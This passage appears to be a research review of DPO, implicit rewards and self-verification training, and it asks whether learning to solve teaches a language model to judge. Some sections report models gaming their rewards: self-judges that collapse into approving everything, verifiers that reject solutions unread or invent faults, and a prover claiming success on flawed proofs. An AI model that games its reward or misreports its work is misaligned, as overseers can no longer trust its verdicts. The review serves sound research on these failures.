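r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

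The first term is the implicit reward. To connect it to preference data, DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(difference in reward), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded preference:

margin = implicit reward of better answer − implicit reward of worse answer

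loss = −log σ(margin)

DPO therefore trains the implicit reward directly and the ranking by likelihood only indirectly, because the margin leaves out any preference the reference model already had. The loss does not include the model's stated verdict, so any improvement in its verdicts has to come from changes to the parameters that writing and judging share.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns the worse answer about 22,000 times the probability of the better one, a difference of 10 in natural log probability. Tuning then gradually narrows the difference.

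| Worse answer's lead | Margin | Loss | Implicit reward favours | Likelihood favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats (start) | 0 | 0.693 | neither | worse answer |
| 5 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | better answer | worse answer |
| 0 nats | 1.0 | 0.313 | better answer | neither |

Halfway through, the loss has dropped by almost a third and the implicit reward ranks the two answers correctly, but the model is still about 150 times as likely to write the worse answer. The better answer becomes the more likely one only when the loss falls below 0.313. If the worse answer started with a lead of 50 nats, which is possible for long answers, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

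The loss can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely. If the log-likelihoods start at −50 for the better answer and −40 for the worse one, the loss falls to 0.474 whether they move to −49 and −44 or to −52 and −47. In the second case, both answers become less likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes this possibility, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that training can drive the loss towards zero by making the worse answer impossible, whatever happens to the better one.

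If tuning makes both answers in a pair less likely, other answers must become more likely. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case with three answers, where A is better than B and both are far better than C. The reference model writes only A and B, so the preference data contain only those two. In a version with invented numbers, the reference model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the tuned model writes A 9%, B 1% and C 90%. The ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to 9, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually writes the worst answer. Real training may not have this result, but the example shows that a model can rank A and B correctly by both likelihood and implicit reward while the answers it writes get worse.

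### Ranking by likelihood

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. A score below 60% is weaker evidence of poor ranking on UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order and a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being right.

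On AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, four tuned models scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing. Length probably explains much of this, because each additional token lowers an answer's likelihood and people usually prefer the longer answer. When the researchers divided log-likelihood by length, the same models scored 53% or 54%.

A low score could mean that tuning failed, or that even perfect tuning would leave some pairs in the wrong order. To separate these, Chen and colleagues calculated an idealised accuracy, the score of a model that optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. If a share α of raters prefer the better answer, that model satisfies

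π(better) / π(worse) = π_ref(better) / π_ref(worse) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

In the earlier example, where the reference model favours the worse answer by 10 nats, tuning would shift the log ratio by 11 nats and correct the ranking if 75% of raters preferred the better answer. If only 60% did, the shift would be 4 nats, and even a perfectly tuned model would still be more likely to write the worse answer. The objective is designed to keep the model near its reference, so some wrong rankings are part of the intended result.

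Less than half of the shortfall is of this kind. The idealised accuracy depends on β. Its median over a range of β values was between 73% and 99% for the four models, 19 to 59 points above their actual scores.

To see what happens during training, the researchers tuned three models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They report in detail on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mainly because the margin widened on pairs already in the right order. Fine-tuning only on the preferred answers didn't help much either.

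These results show that preference tuning rarely reorders likelihoods, but likelihood is a poor measure of judgment. An answer's likelihood depends on its length and wording as well as its quality, so a good answer in unusual words can be less likely than a bad answer in common ones. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy because DPO's designers described the method as raising the relative likelihood of preferred answers, and because a model writes by sampling from its likelihoods. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

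The researchers also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the model's response to a baseline. Early in the tuning of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The researchers suspect that widening the margin between preferred and rejected answers too far damages writing skills acquired in pretraining. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that the same training can improve a model's ranking of given answers while making its own answers worse.

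### How the implicit reward generalises

DPO trains the implicit reward directly, so a learned preference should be clearest there. The usual test compares how often the implicit reward and an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences score the better of two new answers higher.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two methods were equally good on new examples from the training dataset, where the explicit reward model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit reward model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

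That difference can matter when developers use the reward to label further training data. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B for two more rounds on its own responses. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the responses, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used instead.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. The two kinds of reward model can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward:

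explicit reward = u · h

implicit reward = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here h is the hidden representation, a list of numbers the model computes from the prompt and answer, and u is a list of weights that training adjusts. Hidden representations tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. If training leaves them fixed and changes only u, then a step on one pair changes the explicit reward of a new answer in proportion to

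h(new) · (h(better) − h(worse))

So the new answer gains if its representation is closer to that of the better answer, even if the two answers share no words.

The implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens in an answer. Probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word can make "Sure" less likely, even when the two answers mean the same thing. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

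Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for single-token answers, again with fixed hidden representations. Both reward models eventually fit the training data perfectly. But on pairs of tokens that did not appear as answers in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The loss for a pair depends only on the relative probability of its two tokens, so training never changes the relative probability of two other tokens. The implicit rewards of those two tokens stay equal, as they were at the start, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right. The explicit reward model can rank the same unseen tokens correctly if their representations are arranged favorably.

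Real answers are longer, and real training changes the hidden representations, so the researchers also ran experiments without these restrictions. In one, they trained four small models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked these wordings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased them, the explicit reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit rewards had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards. The training data contained only eight wordings, which made it unusually easy for a model to learn the words instead of their meaning.

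The effect was smaller with ordinary preference data. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or RewardMATH, a set of solutions to math problems. The table shows the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
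| Chat | Answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward models were better with reworded answers, but after training on chat, the implicit rewards were 10 points better on mathematics and code. Reliance on tokens does not explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The advantage also complicates Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the implicit reward generalises worse. They tested only chat, question answering and summaries, so their tests may have been more like rewording than a change of subject.

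Razin and colleagues also rule out three other explanations for why the implicit reward does worse. The most interesting is that the same model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing may be harder. They prove that the implicit reward can favour every correct answer by a margin δ even if the probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about 150, so a model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would still almost never write one.

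They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. Yet the model used to compute the implicit reward generated no correct routes. Preference training can therefore teach a model to rank answers it cannot produce, although the ranking appears in its probabilities and not in the text it generates.

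The other two explanations for the difference in generalisation concern how the rewards are calculated. The implicit reward uses the hidden representations at every token of an answer, whereas the explicit reward uses only the representation of the whole answer. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood. Training explicit reward models on every token and removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not eliminate the difference.

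In another variant, which is closer to a stated verdict, the model is asked whether an answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. Training teaches the model to say "Yes" to preferred answers and "No" to rejected ones. Like the explicit reward models, this variant was more robust to rewording than the implicit reward. The same preference data can therefore teach a more general form of judgment if training scores the model's verdict, which standard DPO does not do.

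### Stated verdicts before and after tuning

A model can have a good implicit reward and still give poor verdicts. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compared the two in models trained with DPO on their own judgments of their answers, and found them inconsistent. Training the models to make the two agree improved their ability to judge, which suggests that after ordinary DPO the verdicts did not reflect all the information in the implicit reward.

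*The Value Axis* (2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers used DPO to make 50 models favour particular words, which raised how often they chose the favoured word from 27% to 88%. In ten of these models, they also examined an internal signal that they interpret as the value the model assigns to what it is reading or writing. When the words were in the model's own response, the signal ranked the favoured word highest 24% of the time before tuning and 36% after. When the words were in the user's prompt, the figure barely changed, from 19% to 20%, where chance is 25%. A model acting as a judge reads the answers in its prompt, so a preference that is active only during writing would not help it compare them. But another internal signal rose in both positions, and favouring a word is much simpler than recognising a good answer.

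The most direct test would be to have a model judge answers before and after tuning it on pairs of answers. Few studies do this, and the two closest are from 2024. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama 2 70B. After the model was fine-tuned on demonstrations, its scores ordered pairs of answers as human raters did 65.1% of the time. Adding 1,630 examples of judging to the fine-tuning data raised this to 78.7%. The model then wrote and scored new answers, and the researchers used the best and worst for DPO. Agreement with the raters rose to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after a second.

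The two rounds of DPO used nearly 11,000 pairs of answers, with no further examples of judging, and added 3 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. That is plausible because, with a different scoring prompt, the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations agreed with the raters 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%. Part of the gain may therefore come from following the scoring prompt better rather than from recognizing good answers better.

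*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the procedure with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline for a method that also trains the model's judgments. The baseline applies DPO only to answers, so it shows how the model's judgments change when training does not target them. In the table, win rate compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. The last two columns show how often the model's scores agree with the preferences of people and of GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

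| Stage | Win rate | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 25.5 | 63.2 | 51.5 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 63.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 64.1 | 52.7 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 61.5 | 53.0 |

Tuning on preferences between answers improved the model's writing by 10 points, while its judging showed no clear trend. With 190 prompts in the human comparison and 170 pairs in the GPT-4 comparison, changes of a few points could easily be noise. Still, the view that judging is under-taught predicts this pattern.

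Neither study settles whether preference tuning teaches a model to rank answers, because in both the model labelled its own training pairs. The data contained only the model's existing judgments, including its mistakes, and no new information about what people prefer. A model tuned on independent human preferences would have more to learn from.

More recent work answers related questions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's verdicts by 10 points in one condition and 19 in another, making it more accurate than every leading model tested. But the researchers were training the model to judge, so this doesn't show how tuning a model to write would affect its judging. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) ranks 15 models both as writers and as judges, but those models differ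 in much more than their preference tuning.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares successive training stages, including those of a release with separate versions after fine-tuning on demonstrations, after DPO and after RLVR. The researchers trained each version further into an explicit reward model and tested the result. Post-training improved scores overall, but on reasoning, fine-tuning on demonstrations brought a gain of about 8.5% and the later stages reversed most of it. This suggests that preference tuning does not reliably make a model a better starting point for a reward model. Because every version was trained further before testing, the results don't show how well each would have judged if simply asked.

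The missing experiment would tune a model on human preferences between answers, with no examples of judging, and compare its verdicts on the same unseen pairs before and after. Researchers would also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only the preferred answers. If both copies improved equally at judging, the cause would probably be better instruction following or exposure to good answers. If only the preference-tuned copy improved, the comparisons in the data would have taught it something about judging.

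## Whether learning to solve teaches checking, and what direct training adds

Solving problems and checking solutions draw on much of the same knowledge, so a model that learns to solve harder problems through RLVR might also learn to check solutions to them, even though RLVR doesn't reward its judgments of solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests this by training one copy of a model only to solve problems and another only to check solutions.

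### One copy that solves and one that checks

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model, in sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. The solving copy went through ordinary RLVR, making eight attempts at each problem and receiving a reward for each right answer.

The checking copy followed a longer procedure:

1. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times, and a program labels every attempt right or wrong.
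2. The researchers discard malformed and overlong attempts, along with any problem that the model got wrong every time.
3. They select attempts from many different problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model sees a problem with one of these attempts and judges whether it is right. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

The attempts always come from the current version of the model, so it practises on the mistakes it is making at that point. It gets no reward for solving the problems.

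Without the balancing in step 3, a model can earn a high reward by approving every answer. If 90% of the attempts are right, a judge that approves everything is correct 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is correct 83.5% of the time, so training would favour blanket approval. With equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, the first judge is correct 50% of the time and the second 77.5%.

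After training, the researchers had the models judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training on solving made almost no difference to the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle model's worse. But it added 4.4 points in the largest model, at 7B, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on checking. The researchers conclude that better solving does not bring better checking, but the 7B result is an exception. Three sizes are too few to tell whether larger models would follow the same pattern.

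If 70% of these solutions were right, a judge that approved all of them would be more accurate than every model in the table. A model could therefore have gained a few points just by giving the more common verdict more often.

To test self-evaluation rather than judgment of another model's solutions, the researchers tracked how well the 1.5B model judged its own answers during training. They found no improvement from practice at solving. However, scores from different points in training are hard to compare, because the answers being judged change as the model gets better at solving, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

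Testing whether the verdicts are useful avoids part of this difficulty. The researchers drew many solutions from each 1.5B model and took a majority vote, then repeated the vote taking the model's own verdicts into account. Across four benchmarks, the untrained model's verdicts changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points, and the solving copy's by between −2.2 and +0.2. The checking copy's verdicts raised accuracy on three benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, and left it unchanged on the fourth. Only the copy trained to check gave verdicts worth adding to the vote, though its largest gain amounts to one problem out of 30.

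### Solving practice in four subjects

*To Mix or To Merge* offers a second test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 14 million demonstrations, then trained separate copies with RLVR in different domains. Across the trained models, better solvers tended to be better at judging from the final answer (correlation 0.63) but worse at judging from the full reasoning (−0.53). The next table gives scores, in percent, for four of the copies before and after RLVR, each in its own domain. The judging columns show how well each model judged its own attempts.

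| Domain (benchmark) | Solved | Judging from the answer | Judging from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 → 77.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 91.8 → 93.8 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 → 65.0 | 84.4 → 87.5 | 95.7 → 94.2 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 → 53.8 | 48.3 → 59.1 | 73.4 → 78.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.5 → 90.9 | 81.6 → 87.4 | 72.3 → 61.6 |

After training, the models were better at judging their own attempts from the answer in all four domains, but they improved less at this than at solving. Because they were judging their own attempts, they also had more right answers to approve after training, and a judge that approves most answers would score higher for that reason alone. The positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that solving taught these models to check. When the models judged from the reasoning, they improved in two domains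 and declined in two.

The researchers attribute the low IFEval scores to the judge crediting the model's plan instead of checking its output. For example, if the model's reasoning includes a plan to write exactly three bullet points, the judge may accept an answer with four. That would make the judge approve wrong answers. But after training, the model got only about 9% of the prompts wrong, while about 38% of its verdicts were wrong. If the judged attempts were typical, most of the wrong verdicts must have been rejections of good answers.

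A copy trained on all the domains at once had an extreme form of this problem. It followed the instructions in 93.5% of IFEval prompts, yet scored only 27.5% when judging those attempts from the reasoning. Its average score for judging from the reasoning across the four benchmarks fell from 83.3% to 58.1%. When the researchers trained the specialists separately and merged their parameters, the average stayed at 82.3%, with similar solving ability. How developers combine training tasks can therefore affect self-evaluation even when it hardly affects the answers.

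### What practice at checking does for solving

Training models to check had a more surprising result. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the copies trained to check were never rewarded for solving a problem, but on average across six mathematics benchmarks, they solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve and wrote shorter solutions.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve (%) | Accuracy, trained to check (%) | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
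|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The averages combine benchmarks with different results. At 7 billion parameters, the checking copy was 3.8 points ahead on MATH-500 but 6.4 points behind on AIME 2025.

Learning to check probably helps with solving partly because checking an answer without a reference often means working the problem out. The researchers suggest that the model also learns to notice its own mistakes as it works. To test this, they collected Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include errors. Each model then had to continue from the faulty opening. The checking copy recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the solving copy recovered only slightly more often. Since the two trained copies solve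 problems about equally well without a faulty opening, this difference suggests that the checking copy is better at detecting errors.

At least for the smallest model, the checking copy didn't have to improve much to match the solving copy. With a majority vote, the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH-500, the solving copy 54.2% and the checking copy 55.2%, so practice at solving had added only two points. The researchers attribute the checking copy's shorter solutions to fewer pointless checks, but RLVR may instead have made the solving copy's reasoning longer.

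Tan and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a model with 8 billion parameters jointly to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. It scored 4.7 points higher on average across four mathematics benchmarks than a model from the same starting point that was trained only to solve problems. However, it had also been through two additional training stages, which could account for part of its lead.

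The results also suggest that rewarding a model for correct verdicts teaches it to judge better than having it imitate a teacher's judgments. After the first stage, in which the model imitated judgments written by a stronger model, choosing whichever of its own solutions it rated highest was worse than choosing one at random on two of five benchmarks. After the final stage, which rewarded correct verdicts, choosing the top-rated solution beat choosing at random on all five, by up to 8.6 points. Weighting a majority vote by the model's verdicts also helped on all five, compared with two of five after the previous stage.

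Alternating between phases of training on solving and on checking raised the average accuracy of the three Qwen2.5 models above that of copies trained only to solve, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points from the smallest model to the largest. These gains are small, but they took no additional training steps. Training on both tasks within every step helped only the smallest model, by 0.9 points, and lowered the largest model's accuracy by 1.7 points.

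### Teaching a verifier to find the fault

A correct verdict is enough to filter answers, but a model that revises its work also has to find what is wrong. Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't teach this directly, because a verifier gets the same reward for rejecting a wrong solution whether it finds the real error or invents one. On very hard problems where fewer than 20% of attempts are right, a verifier can be correct more than 80% of the time by rejecting every solution without reading it.

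Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give an example of an error that a verifier should catch. A sequence begins with the numbers 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. Qwen3-8B answered 1010, which is the average of the starting numbers. The right answer is 1347, because the larger starting numbers come later and are therefore included in more of the averages. The same model approved the incorrect solution when it checked it.

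A reference solution makes the fault easier to find, since the verifier can compare the two instead of solving the problem again. Self-trained verification uses this to let a model act as its own teacher. The teacher sees the problem, the attempted solution and the reference, while the student, which is the same model with a different prompt, sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with those the teacher would give for the same text, and moves the student's closer:

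loss = D(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities) + λ × verdict loss

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The verdict loss is a reinforcement learning term that rewards correct verdicts, and λ sets its weight. After training, the verifier works without a reference.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier in a loop where Qwen3-8B writes a solution and the verifier either accepts it or sends back feedback for Qwen3-8B to use in revising it. They used problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts ("hard") or never solved ("hardest"). The table shows the percentage of science problems solved.

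| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.0 | 23.6 |

Using the untrained model as its own verifier had almost no effect, while using the trained verifier raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 1.5% to 21.0%. With the trained verifier, the small model also outperformed two much larger ones, though the verification loop let it revise its answers repeatedly.

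The improvement was smaller in mathematics. On the hard problems, accuracy after 20 rounds was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest problems, accuracy was 5.5% with the trained verifier, compared with 2.7% for Qwen3-32B without a verifier.

Other ways of training the verifier worked less well on the mathematics problems. Rewarding verdicts alone helped only slightly, and adding a reward for feedback that GPT-5.2 rated highly had little effect. Fine-tuning the student on feedback written by the teacher didn't help. The researchers suggest that a student trained this way sees only the teacher's text, so it never practices continuing from its own text when that differs from the teacher's.

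Verdict rewards worked well in the two-way experiment but gave a weak result in Wu and Raghunathan's. The two-way experiment measured the verdicts themselves, while Wu and Raghunathan measured whether solutions improved after several revisions. Wu and Raghunathan also trained on problems that the model always got wrong, which the two-way experiment left out. Both results make sense if rewarding verdicts mainly teaches a model to give better verdicts.

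Wu and Raghunathan measured the value of the feedback separately by replacing the verifier's verdicts with the true labels. They compared its feedback with a bare message that the solution appeared to be incorrect. On the hard mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points, and training added another 3.2. So the untrained model could already give useful criticism when told which solutions were wrong, and its verdicts were part of what limited its performance. Verdicts could matter even more for questions with only a few possible answers, where each rejection rules one out.

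The trained verifier's explanations remain unreliable. In a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the final answer, but it criticised the solution for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours and then gave the same figure as the correct one.

To test whether practice at solving also improves checking, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR until it stopped improving, then had it verify its own work. It did this only slightly better than the original Qwen3-8B did when verifying the trained model's work. Self-trained verification still brought substantial gains when applied to this stronger model.

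Finally, they trained this stronger model to revise its solutions using the trained verifier's feedback, with a reward based on the final answer. Its first attempts also improved. Without a verifier at test time, it solved 47.7% of the hard problems, up from 36.7%, while further RLVR brought no gain. Most of the improvement in first attempts did not depend on the trained verifier. Averaged over both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier's feedback, and to 29.8% when the model gave itself feedback during training. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when the two accuracies were 43.3% and 39.4%.

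### Grading the verifier's reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used human experts to address the same problem in mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A proof has no final number for a program to compare, so its reasoning has to be judged directly. The paper reports that models trained on final answers often approve proofs with obvious flaws, which is further evidence that learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to check solutions.

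Experts first scored machine-written proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. This left the loophole described above, because the verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults.

The researchers had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. When the verifier's reward also depended on this check, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier's ratings were used both in the reward and to measure quality, so part of the rise may come from the verifier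 learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The model that writes the proofs needed separate training to judge them. It could use criticism from the verifier, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore trained it to follow each proof with an honest assessment. Leaving out a requirement about format, its reward is

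reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The proof score now comes from the verifier, and the quality rating comes from meta-verification. If the quality rating is 1, the reward is as follows.

| Proof score | Claimed score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

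Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing the flaw earns a higher reward still. The reward therefore doesn't encourage bad proofs that are easy to assess, but it does encourage proofs whose flaws the verifier misses, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. Experts labelled these proofs at first. In the last two rounds, the labels came entirely from repeated analyses by the verifier, checked by meta-verification.

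The finished model wrote and checked its proofs in a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. Experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Direct training can therefore make a model a useful judge of its own proofs, but this training relied on expert grades at the start.

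### A judge that learns to approve everything

Each of these methods compares the model's verdicts with something outside the model, such as a known answer, a reference solution or an expert's grade. Without such a standard, a model that sets its own reward can raise it by grading its own answers more leniently. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call the result "always-yes collapse".

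Researchers trained Command R7B, a model from Cohere, to follow detailed instructions. Another model broke each prompt into a checklist of requirements, such as a length limit or a word to avoid. Command R7B then answered the prompt and judged its own answer against each item, and the share of items it approved became its reward. After 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Fixed rules determine the IFEval score, so a change in how strictly the model judged answers could not have caused the drop.

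A little algebra shows why the same model's two roles interfere. If π(y) is the probability of writing answer y and R(y) is the reward for it, then

average reward = Σ π(y) × R(y)

change in average reward ≈ Σ (change in π(y)) × R(y) + Σ π(y) × (change in R(y))

The first sum grows when the model writes more of the answers that its judge rates highly, and the second grows when the judge gives higher ratings to answers the model already writes. With a separate, fixed judge, the second sum is zero. When one set of parameters does both jobs, training can increase either sum, and nothing makes it favor better answers over higher ratings. Once the judge approves everything, the model can't learn any more from the reward because every answer earns the same amount.

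Dash and colleagues also blame shared blind spots for the collapse, because a model may be most likely to overrate the answers it writes most readily. Another of their experiments helps separate the two causes. It used the initial version of Command R7B as a fixed judge, which removes the second sum but keeps most of the blind spots. After 200 steps, the model scored 73.8% on IFEval, almost the same as at the start. With the same checklists but GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, as the judge, it reached 82.4%. Freezing the judge seems to prevent the collapse, but the model's own judgment was too poor to improve its answers.

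The researchers then tried to stabilise training with a judge that keeps learning. They added four measures:

- The model judges each item several times, and the reward depends on the share of approvals.
- It also practises on answers whose correct verdicts are known.
- It practises on its recent answers, using its own verdicts as labels when the votes are sufficiently one-sided.
- A penalty discourages approvals in answers that failed overall.

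With a strong penalty, the model scored 74.8% on IFEval. Weakening the penalty raised the score to 75.6%, probably because the stronger version also suppressed deserved approvals. Adding the model's recent answers to an otherwise similar setup gave 76.3%, and increasing the votes from three to eight raised that to 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the judge would remain stable for 400. The best result is 3 points above the starting score, compared with gains of 10 to 11 points from outside judges, though those runs lasted 500 steps.

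A judge can collapse toward one verdict even when its labels come from outside the model. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to imitate another model's safety verdicts on the small model's own writing. As the writing became safer, "Safe" became the correct label for nearly every example. The model began to answer "Safe" almost regardless of the text, and on a test set that was half unsafe, it called fewer than 10% of the examples unsafe. The researchers then trained the verdicts only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text, which balanced the labels as the batches in the two-way experiment did, and accuracy reached about 86%.

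Excessive severity can also make a model's judgment useless as a reward. In *RLVP* (2026), a model acts as a critic of its own behaviour, flagging broken rules. In tasks where every attempt failed, the critic caught all the violations that a programmed rule caught, but it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training on the programmed rule worked in every run, while training on the critic had no effect. Training on a frozen critic also failed, so the researchers attribute the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the critic during training. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to flag problems for human review but too noisy to train on.

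### Recipes that now include judging

Some developers now reward correct verdicts during post-training. *FABSVer* (2026) describes several research methods from 2025 that reward solving and self-verification in the same reinforcement learning run. The request for a verdict is a separate prompt in one method and the next turn of the conversation in another. Self-Evaluation Elicitation, which trains a model to predict a judge's scores, is part of the same trend. *DeepSeekMath-V2* applied the idea on a large scale in November 2025, though in a specialised model for proofs.

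Self-verification has since become part of how a general reasoning model is trained. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan, a Chinese company that employs several of the researchers behind the two-way experiment. The model's developers observed that even advanced models often struggle to assess solutions they can produce. When the model's problem solving stops improving during reinforcement learning, they switch to a phase in which it judges its own recent attempts.

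This phase concentrates on difficult cases. The weight of the verdicts depends on the quality of the attempts, which is meant to prevent shortcuts. The developers say the phase speeds up training and improves the model's solutions, but they give no measurements. They also call verification the easier task because it usually earns higher rewards. That is weak evidence, since guessing between two verdicts can earn half the available reward, while guessing the answer to a hard problem earns almost nothing.

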